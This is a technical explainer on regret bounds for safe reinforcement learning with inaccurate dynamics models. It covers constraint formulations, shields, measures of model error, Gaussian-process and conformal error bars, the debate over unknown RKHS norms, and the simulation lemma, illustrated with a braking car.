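# Regret bounds for safe reinforcement learning with an inaccurate dynamics model

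## The setting: learning safely with an approximate model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may cause, in stricter versions from the first action onwards. Many such agents learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action, and use it to plan. The model is never exactly right, so the agent usually collects less reward than it could have, and its safety checks can fail. Regret is the lost reward. A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on regret, and for agents that plan with a model, this limit depends on how wrong the model can be.

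Suppose a car has to learn how strongly its brakes respond, and must keep to the speed limit while it learns.

### States, rewards and the effective horizon

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state (for the car, its position and speed), chooses an action (a brake or throttle setting), receives a reward (such as distance covered) and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π.

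The return of a policy, J(π), is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards usually discounted:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for an average over chance events, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting works as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

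The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps ahead that still count. If no single reward exceeds 1, no return exceeds 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.95 the horizon is 20 steps, or two seconds if the car acts every tenth of a second. If the safety cost is discounted at the same rate, a collision four seconds ahead carries only about 13% of its full weight. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with estimated models, treats the horizon as tunable, since a shorter one can reduce the loss when data are scarce. Other papers use episodes of T steps without discounting, and T then replaces 1/(1−γ).

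### The true dynamics and the learned model

The true dynamics describe how the state actually changes after an action. They are often written as next state = f(state, action) + noise, where f is fixed but unknown to the agent. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) split f into a part known in advance and a part that the agent must learn from data. For the car, the known part includes the ordinary mechanics that gives its position from its speed, and the learned part includes the braking force, which depends on wear, load and tyres.

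Agents learn models mainly so that they need less real experience. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a leading model-free method for Atari video games (one that learns a policy without a dynamics model) needs millions of frames, or many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. A robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. With a model, the agent can simulate thousands of trips between two real ones. It can use them to search for a good next action at every step, or to train a policy in advance. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that methods with a model have better regret bounds than methods without one, though they take more computation and memory.

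Safety is a second reason to use a model, since only a prediction can warn of a bad outcome before the agent causes it. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) uses a single learned model both to generate the simulated runs that train the policy and to screen the actions the policy proposes in real runs. An error in that model therefore affects both the reward and the safety check.

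The errors are also systematic, because planning can settle on a policy that leads to states the agent has never visited, where the model has no data to support its predictions. Some methods therefore put error bars on the model. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep a set of plausible dynamics that contains the true f with a stated probability. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of sample dynamics and accept a policy only if it is safe in every one. In their example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting piles of tyres, and they reject a policy if the car hits the tyres in even one sample.

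### Three ways to state a safety requirement

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second signal, the cost, and a constraint on that cost. The car might incur a cost of 1 for every step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the constraint. A policy that satisfies one of them can badly violate another.

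One of the most popular safety constraints is a budget on expected cost. If C(π) is the expected sum of costs under the true dynamics, the constraint is C(π) ≤ d for some budget d. Since C has the same mathematical form as the return, much of the mathematics for rewards also applies to costs. But a constraint on the average allows large violations on individual trips. For example, a budget of one expected step above the speed limit per trip permits a car that stays within the limit on 99 trips and speeds for 100 steps on the hundredth.

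Another version requires the constraint to hold at each step with at least a stated probability p. Brunke and colleagues write this as Pr(cₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p for every step k, where cₖ is positive when the system breaks the constraint. Even when p is high, a violation can be likely over a long trip. If each step has a 0.99 probability of satisfying the constraint and failures at different steps are independent, a trip of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding a violation. A joint chance constraint instead caps the probability of any violation during the whole trip.

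Joint constraints are hard to solve directly, but Wachi and colleagues describe a workaround. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the second also limits the first. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this bound into the cost function, which assigns 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one. Over the T+1 states of a trip, these costs add up to the number of unsafe states minus δ, so an expected total of zero or less keeps the probability of any unsafe state at or below δ. With discounting, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order δT(1−γ). A policy can satisfy the joint constraint and still fail this stricter one. The car that speeds on one trip in a hundred has a 1% chance of speeding on any given trip, but its expected number of unsafe steps per trip is 1, which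 is a hundred times a limit of 0.01.

The strictest requirement is that the agent never enter a set of unsafe states, such as every state in which the car has hit something. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits like this where a single violation is catastrophic, and softer ones where the system can recover, as from a minor velocity overshoot. It also warns that hard limits need accurate models. With a learned model, the requirement tends to be only that violations are unlikely. Anderson and colleagues, for example, define a set of unsafe states but require that each policy after the first have a probability below δ of being in one.

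Their exception for the first policy shows that methods also differ in when the rule applies. Many CMDP algorithms guarantee safety only once learning has converged. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues require the policy of every episode to stay within the budget. This requires prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. Both groups therefore assume that a safe prior policy exists, a cautious policy that meets the constraint for every dynamics the agent considers possible at the start. For the car, it might be to drive slowly and brake very early. Anderson and colleagues assume no prior knowledge of the environment, so they place no safety condition on the first policy.

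### Shields

A policy that is still learning will sometimes propose a dangerous action. A shield is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put it. The shield can go before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or go after the agent and replace only its unsafe choices.

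Anderson and colleagues work through a case that fits the car. The car's speed is 0.9, in units where the limit is 1. An acceleration of a adds 0.1a to the speed in one step, plus an error between −0.01 and 0.01. The shield allows for the worst error and requires 0.9 + 0.1a + 0.01 ≤ 1, which gives a ≤ 0.9. If the policy proposes a = 1, the shield substitutes 0.9, although a = 1 would be safe if there were no error.

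Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present shielding as a method that gives provable safety during both learning and deployment. The proof, however, applies to the model used to compute the shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software generates that model from the simulated environment itself, so this is not a problem. In one test, a slippery grid world with lava, the shield computes the risk of every action in every state and applies a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, which keeps the agent at a minimum distance from the lava. There is no exact model for a real car. A shield computed from an inaccurate model can allow an unsafe action or block a safe one, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that the blocked action may be the optimal one.

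### Regret, and the policy it is measured against

Regret is the return of a comparison policy minus the return of the learner, so it is defined only once a comparison policy is chosen. Any learner has low regret if the comparison policy is poor enough. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the comparison policy may not be very good.

In safe reinforcement learning the usual choice, written π⋆, is the best safe policy for the true dynamics: the one with the highest return among all policies, within a stated class, that satisfy the constraint. Comparing with the best policy of any kind would count obedience to the speed limit as a loss. If the agent uses policy πₙ in episode n, its cumulative regret over N episodes is

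R(N) = [J(π⋆) − J(π₁)] + [J(π⋆) − J(π₂)] + … + [J(π⋆) − J(π_N)]

with every return computed under the true dynamics. Average regret is R(N)/N. Simple regret is the regret of the final policy alone, whatever happened on the way. Suppose the best safe policy earns 10 per episode, and two cars learn for five episodes and then keep the policy of the fifth:

| | Returns in episodes 1 to 5 | Cumulative regret | Average regret | Simple regret |
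|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 4, 6, 7, 9, 9 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Car B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 40 | 8 | 0 |

Car A is better by the first two measures and Car B by the third. Which measure to use depends on whether the learning period counts. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits*, contrast a medical trial with the testing of a cosmetic cream. Each wrong treatment in the trial harms an ill patient, so cumulative regret matters. The maker of the cream cares only about the formula that finally goes on sale.

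The two aims also conflict. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for bandit problems, in which the learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and has no changing state to track. The smaller the learner's guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. A learner with very low cumulative regret rarely tries the options that look bad, so it has little evidence to correct an early mistake about them.

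Safe learning with a model has guarantees for both simple and cumulative regret. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that its agent stays safe while it learns and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. The near-optimality result concerns simple regret. Wendl and colleagues object that such an agent may perform arbitrarily poorly while it explores, and they bound cumulative regret instead.

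Most of these results describe how fast regret grows with the number of episodes, N. R(N) = O(√N) means that, for some constant K, regret is at most K√N once N is large. With K = 10, cumulative regret is at most 100 after 100 episodes and at most 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, so the bound on average regret per episode falls from 1 to 0.1. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than N, and average regret then shrinks towards zero. Under linear regret, O(N), the agent may keep losing the same amount per episode indefinitely. The notation omits K, which can be very large, but it can show how regret depends on other quantities. For an MDP with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, *Reinforcement Learning* gives the best achievable worst-case regret as O(√(HSAT)), ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundredfold increase in the number of states increases this regret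 tenfold.

An algorithm with a sublinear regret bound may still play suboptimal policies infinitely often, as *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. For example, a car that drove badly in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and perfectly in all the others, would have regret of order √N after N episodes, even though the bad trips would never stop.

### Two harms from one wrong model

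Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a sign where the limit drops to 20. Its brakes actually slow it at 5 m/s², so the best lawful plan is to start braking 50 metres before the sign.

If the model's braking rate is 4 m/s², the car starts to brake 62.5 metres before the sign, slows to 20 m/s too early, and covers the last 12.5 metres at that speed. It loses about 0.2 seconds but stays within the limit. If the model's braking rate is 6 m/s², the car starts to brake about 42 metres before the sign and passes it at 22 m/s. This breaks the limit, but the car takes slightly less time than under the best lawful plan, so its regret is negative.

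The model is wrong by 1 m/s² in both cases. An engineer who knows only that the error is no larger than this can have the car plan for the weakest braking consistent with its estimate. If the estimate is 5 m/s², the car plans for 4. It then keeps the limit whatever the true braking is, but loses 0.2 seconds if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and about 0.35 seconds if they deliver 6. The safety margin replaces a possible violation with a certain but small loss of reward, provided the error really is at most 1 m/s². A limit like this on how far the model's predictions are from the true dynamics, whether assumed or proved, is called a model error bound. Given such a bound, how much return can the agent lose, and how badly can it break its constraints?

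## Ways to measure model error, and where the bound comes from

A bound on model error can apply to a parameter, a predicted state, or a probability distribution over next states. For example, a model's value for a car's braking rate might be wrong by 1 m/s². If the car acts every tenth of a second, the predicted speed is then wrong by 0.1 m/s after one step of full braking. The distance between the predicted and true distributions can be negligible or close to the maximum, depending on how much the car's speed varies at random. A model can look accurate by one of these measures and useless by another, and theorems about regret and safety use all three.

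### Distance, total variation and KL divergence

The most direct measure of model error is the distance between the predicted and true next states, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖, where x is a state and action together, f̂(x) is the model's prediction, and f(x) is the true next state before noise. This distance has physical units, so an engineer can check it against a measurement, but it compares only average outcomes. For example, if worn brakes slow a car at 4 m/s² half of the time and 6 m/s² the other half, a model that always predicts 5 m/s² has zero error by this measure, even though each prediction is off by 1 m/s².

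Total variation distance compares whole distributions. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. If P is the true distribution of the next state s′ and Q is the model's, then

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51, it is 0.01. If the distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one is 0.01, the model's probability that the car will be speeding at the next step is wrong by at most 0.01. The simulation lemma, the standard result that bounds the loss in return caused by one-step model error, often starts from total variation for this reason.

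Total variation distance doesn't measure how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose the car has no noise, its next speed will be exactly 20 m/s, and the model predicts 20.001 m/s. The event "the speed is exactly 20 m/s" has probability 1 in reality and 0 under the model. The total variation distance is therefore 1, the maximum, and it would also be 1 if the model predicted 90 m/s.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

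KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s′) ln [P(s′)/Q(s′)]

For the two coins it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.51) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.49), or about 0.0002. Pinsker's inequality connects this number to total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Here the right-hand side is √0.0001 = 0.01, so the inequality is almost exact. A KL bound can look better than it is, because a KL divergence of 0.02 allows an event's probability to be wrong by 0.1.

KL divergence is convenient because it adds up over independent observations. For 100 tosses of each coin it is 0.02, so by Pinsker's inequality the probabilities of any event involving those tosses differ by at most 0.1 between the two coins. No test can therefore reliably tell the coins apart. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a model that outputs probabilities, also reduces KL divergence averaged over the data. At least one published regret theorem for a shielded learner assumes a KL bound.

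Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance using KL divergence, but a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose the brakes fail once in 1,000 steps under the true dynamics P, and the model Q gives failure a probability of zero. The total variation distance is only 0.001, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite because it contains ln(0.001/0). KL(Q‖P) is about 0.001, so a KL bound is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution comes first. If the KL divergence is above 2, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

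### How noise converts distance into probability

With random noise, a small shift in the predicted state no longer changes a probability from 1 to 0. Suppose the true and predicted next states both have Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ, and their centres are a distance d apart. Then

TV = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≤ 0.4 d/σ and KL = d²/2σ²

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For the car's error of 0.1 m/s, this gives:

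| Noise σ | Total variation distance | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 m/s | above 0.999 | 5 (no information) |

As long as d is small compared with σ, halving the noise doubles the total variation distance, so the bound gets worse even though a car with less noise is easier to predict. To allow for model error, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues adds a penalty to the predicted cost, whose weight is also proportional to 1/σ. If σ were close to zero, the penalty would be so large that the car would use its safe prior policy wherever the model had any noticeable uncertainty.

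### Errors on the data and errors everywhere

Suppose the car's deceleration is b₁p + b₂p², where p is the position of the brake pedal between 0 and 1, and every trip so far has used p = 0.5. Three models fit the data equally well:

| b₁ | b₂ | Deceleration at p = 0.5 | Deceleration at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | 2.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

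If the middle row is the true model, the other two fit the data perfectly despite large parameter errors (1 in b₁ and 2 in b₂), but their predictions are off by 1 m/s² in an emergency stop. A small parameter error limits the prediction error, but the limit depends on the state. In a linear model, where the next state is Θx for some matrix Θ, the prediction error at x is at most ‖Θ̂ − Θ‖ · ‖x‖. A parameter error of 0.01 then allows a prediction error of up to 0.1 where ‖x‖ is 10, and up to 1 where ‖x‖ is 100.

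Training usually yields an average error over the data, but a safety check needs a limit for every state and action the agent might reach. Suppose hard braking makes up one in 1,000 steps of the data, and the model is wrong by 1 m/s² on those steps and right on all others. Its average error is 0.001 m/s². On a policy that brakes hard on half of its steps, the model has an average error of 0.5 m/s², 500 times as large. In general, a new policy can multiply the average error by as much as it multiplies the frequency of any state and action, and this factor has no limit if the state and action never occurred in the data.

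### Calibrated models

A bound does not have to be a single number. It can be narrow where the agent has data and wide elsewhere. A calibrated model provides such a bound in the form of error bars. After n episodes it consists of a prediction μₙ(x), an uncertainty wₙ(x) and a multiplier βₙ. In the definition that Wendl and colleagues use, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for each component of the state:

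|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙwₙ(x) for every x and every n

This is much stricter than an ordinary 95% error bar, which applies to only one point. If 95% error bars held independently at 100 points, the chance that all of them held would be 0.6%. The points where they fail matter more in planning, because a policy looks best where the model overestimates the reward or underestimates the cost.

### Bounds from repeated observation

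Concentration is the tendency of an estimate to settle close to the true value as observations accumulate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of heads in n independent tosses of a coin is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 tosses and 95% confidence, that distance is 0.014, which is too large to distinguish a coin with a 0.50 probability of heads from one with a probability of 0.51.

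The same method bounds the total variation distance of a model with S possible next states. These form 2^S events, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives

TV ≤ √((S ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n)

where n counts how often the agent has tried that action in that state. With 100 states, 10,000 tries and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.06. Ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many tries.

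Before any data arrive, one has to assume that the list of states is complete, that the agent observes the state fully, and that the same probabilities apply on every try. Brakes that wear out violate the last assumption. A learning agent also chooses what to try based on earlier results, so proofs use slightly wider limits that hold at all times simultaneously.

In a continuous state space, the agent practically never visits the same state twice, so it cannot rely on visit counts. It must infer the dynamics f at one point from data at other points, which requires an assumption about how abruptly f can change.

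### Gaussian-process error bars and the norm bound

A Gaussian process is a standard method for this kind of inference. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that sets how closely the values of f at x and x′ are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. The method then computes a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty w(x) from the data. After one observation with a noise variance of 0.01, w is 0.10 at the observed point and 0.80 one length scale away. At three length scales it is nearly 1, its value without any data.

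For a given kernel, w depends on where the agent took its data and not on what it measured. If f changes more abruptly than expected, w does not grow, so the multiplier β has to allow for this. Vignola and colleagues use

βₙ = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(D/δ)))

where D is the number of components of the state. The information gain γ measures the most that the number of observations so far could have reduced the uncertainty. B is a norm bound. Each kernel defines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and gives each of them a norm, which is larger for functions that change more abruptly. With the squared exponential kernel, any function that changes by 1 within a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10. For B = 10, γ = 20, D = 4 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier comes to about 17.

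This works even if the true function is not random. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm stayed within the bound.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) splits the error into a part due to missing data, proportional to B, and a part due to noise. It bounds the noise part on a grid of points, then adds a term for the gaps between them. The result depends heavily on what the engineer knows about the noise. With a grid of 2,500 points, cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the multiplier on the noise by about 15% if the engineer knows that extreme noise is no more common than under a Gaussian distribution, but tenfold if the engineer knows only the variance. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*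 (Lahr, Scampicchio et al., 2026) derives error bars that hold with certainty when the noise never exceeds a known limit.

A Gaussian-process bound therefore requires a suitable kernel, a value for B and some knowledge of the noise before any data arrive. A complete safety proof usually requires more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) assumes known noise variances, disturbances of bounded size, and a backup policy that can keep the system within a safe set of states forever. It also assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning f changes by at most some constant L per unit change in x. The kernel's length scales come from fitting the data.

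### A declared gap between simulator and reality

An engineer can also specify a bound directly. Wendl and colleagues let the first model be a simulator μ₀ with a stated error bound u(x), meaning |f(x) − μ₀(x)| ≤ u(x) for every x. Vignola and colleagues express the bound through B. If k(x, x) = 1, then B = 1 implies that every component of the true next state is within 1 unit of the simulator's prediction, at every state and action.

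In this case the bound is an assumption. It may be reasonable, for example if the manufacturer's tests put the braking rate between 4 and 6 m/s². A single clear exception in the agent's own data would refute it, but those data cannot confirm it for states the agent has never visited. Assuming a very wide gap doesn't solve the problem, because the safe prior policy has to be safe for every case the gap allows. If the gap includes a car with no brakes, the only safe policy may be to stay parked.

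### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives an error bar from past errors, without a kernel or a norm bound. It sorts t past prediction errors and takes the q-th smallest as the error bar, where q is (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 past errors and δ = 0.05, the error bar is the 95th smallest. The next error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it exceeds the error bar with probability at most 5%. For δ = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 past errors.

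The ranks are equally likely only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This must be assumed in advance, and a learning agent tends to violate the assumption because each new policy visits different states. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) considers systems whose friction or gravity can change between episodes. It uses an adaptive version that adjusts the threshold as new errors come in. The shield predicts the next state for several candidate actions, adds the threshold to its safety margin and rejects actions whose predicted states don't meet the larger margin. In simulations, this reduced violations compared with other methods. However, adaptive versions generally control the long-run share of misses rather than the probability of a miss at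 each step.

Even with exchangeable errors, the 5% is an average over all predictions. If one step in 1,000 involves hard braking, the error bars could fail on every one of those steps and still meet the target. This guarantee is much weaker than calibration, which requires the error bars to hold everywhere at once.

### The objection that nobody knows B

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both assume in their proofs that B is known. Wendl et al. also assume known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost. Fiedler, Menn et al. (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that there is currently no way to derive B from realistic engineering knowledge. They examine the mathematical expressions for the norm, such as a penalty on high frequencies, and find none that converts a fact an engineer might know into a value for B.

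Their example is SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller while avoiding settings whose performance falls below a safety threshold. The unknown function in SafeOpt is the controller's performance rather than the dynamics, but the error bars are of the same kind. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, all implementations of SafeOpt and its variants have replaced the formula for β with a hand-picked value, such as 2, 3 or 4. One reason is that the older formulas often give error bars so wide that the algorithm cannot explore.

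To see what this does to safety, they generated a function with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times per setting:

| Error bars | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| β = 2, set by hand | 2,862 |
| Formula with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |

They had set δ to 0.01, which allows about 100 unsafe runs. This was a single artificial function, so the result shows that hand-set error bars can fail badly, but not how often they fail on real machines. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that such settings have worked in reported applications. They also tested β = 2 on 100 random functions, with 10,000 data sets for each. On average, a function went outside its error bars somewhere in 27% of its data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. These failures occur partly because, far from any data, error bars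 with β = 2 extend only 2 units from the prediction, whereas a function with a norm of 10 can be up to 10 units away.

A very large B would be safe, but it can stop exploration, and engineers have no way to judge what counts as very large. The kernel's length scale is also a problem, because a function can belong to the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel with one length scale but not with another.

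Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise. One measurement y at x then guarantees that

f(x′) ≥ y − E − L‖x′ − x‖

Suppose the car measures a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² with the pedal at 0.9. With E = 0.1 and L = 6, full braking must deliver at least 3.8 m/s². Given L and E, this guarantee is certain and does not involve a kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

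Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. They estimate B from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) did for the same problem. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the observations so far and sets B near the top of the range of their norms. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with B = 25, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found it.

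The proof, however, assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this is essentially a Bayesian setting, in which the user has prior beliefs about which functions are likely. If those beliefs are wrong, they can cause the same problems as a wrong B.

Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a finite set of observations gives only a lower bound on the norm. The true function could always have a narrow spike between two observed points. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm by extrapolation. As the observed points become denser, the norm of the fitted function rises towards the true norm at a rate that depends on how smooth the function is, and they use this to estimate the limit. They assume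 that the function is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, and that they can measure it safely and without noise. Engineers can meet the second condition when they want to copy an existing controller, but an agent exploring unknown dynamics cannot. The method also excludes the squared exponential kernel, which Goodall uses, as do Fiedler and colleagues.

The problem is still open in general. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes a common workaround, multiplying the norm of the fitted function by a safety factor greater than 1. The data don't show how large that factor should be. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) proves error bars for an approximation to Gaussian processes, but these error bars also require B.

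### Ensemble error bars

Large applications often use neural networks, for which no comparable formula is available. Wendl and colleagues prove their theorems for calibrated models but run their experiments with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data. They use the standard deviation of the networks' predictions in place of w. In simulation, the method stayed within its safety budget on all five tasks in which the true dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. In five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car, it also stayed within the budget and roughly doubled the prior policy's return.

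This is good evidence that ensembles can work, but it doesn't show that they are calibrated. Networks trained only on data from a half-pressed brake pedal may all extend the same curve to full braking, so that their predictions are close together but wrong by 1 m/s². Engineers can widen or narrow the error bars to fit a separate set of test data, but this corrects them only on average over those data. A clean safety record is also limited evidence when failures are rare. If each trip had a 3% chance of a violation, about one in twenty series of 100 independent trips would still have no violations.

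When the sample dynamics come from a Gaussian process, Vignola and colleagues prove that a certain number of samples is enough for at least one to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, with a stated probability. This number grows exponentially with B². For a state with four components and 95% confidence, their formula gives at least 21 samples if B = 1 and more than 10²² if B = 5. In their experiments, far fewer samples were enough to find safe policies, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

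## How one-step error becomes lost return

A planner predicts a trajectory by applying its model repeatedly, so a small error in one step can affect hundreds of later ones. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in a 2002 paper on efficient exploration, bounds the total effect on the return. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual bound is far too loose for poor models and derives the tightest possible one.

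### Deriving the simulation lemma

Take a fixed policy. The value V(s) of a state s is the return that the policy really earns from there onwards, and V̂(s) is the return that the model predicts. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, both values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The lemma needs two limits on the error of a single step, and both must hold in every state and for every policy:

- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward.
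- ε_T is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, Σ|P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)|, where P is the true distribution and P̂ the model's. This is twice the total variation distance.

Kearns and Singh limited the error of each probability separately, and later work replaced this with a limit on the sum.

The proof uses the fact that a value is one reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

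V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one line from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), splits the gap into three parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The reward part is at most ε_R. The transition part comes from weighting the next states wrongly. The errors in the probabilities add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from every V(s′) changes nothing. If the constant is the midpoint of the range of values, no remaining value is larger than 1/(2(1−γ)), and the transition part is at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The last part is the gap that already exists at the next state. If G is the largest gap in any state, this part is at most γG, so

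G ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γG

Solving for G gives the simulation lemma:

G ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The reward error has one factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), because the agent can incur it at every step. The transition error has two factors because it can also occur at every step, and each time it can change all later rewards. Doubling a long horizon therefore doubles the return lost to reward errors but roughly quadruples the return lost to transition errors. For H steps without discounting, the same argument gives ε_R H + ε_T H(H−1)/4.

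### The tight version

The recursion adds the full transition error at every step, as if each step misplaced new probability. If ε_T = 0.02, the total variation distance is 0.01 per step, so the summed bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 200, although total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance. Suppose a real car and a simulated car start in the same state, and their random transitions are coupled so that they stay together as often as possible. If they are together at one step, they stay together at the next with probability at least 1 − ε_T/2, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. With ε_T = 0.02, this bound is 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200,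 so the total variation distance is at most 0.63 and 0.87, respectively.

While the cars are together, their expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. After they separate, the rewards can differ by 1, the most possible. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−ε_T/2)^t. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up all the steps gives

G ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2))

A two-state example shows that this bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. In one state the car cruises and earns 1 per step. In the other it has broken down permanently and earns nothing. Suppose the real car never breaks down, so a cruising car has a value of 1/(1−γ). In the model, cruising earns only 1 − ε_R per step, and the car breaks down with probability ε_T/2 at each step. Its predicted value is therefore (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)), and the gap between the real and predicted values equals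 the bound. The transition error acts like extra discounting, because discounting acts like a chance that the trip ends at each step.

With γ = 0.99 no value exceeds 100. If the model's rewards are exact (ε_R = 0), the two bounds are:

| ε_T | Total variation distance per step | Usual bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
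| 0.2 | 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

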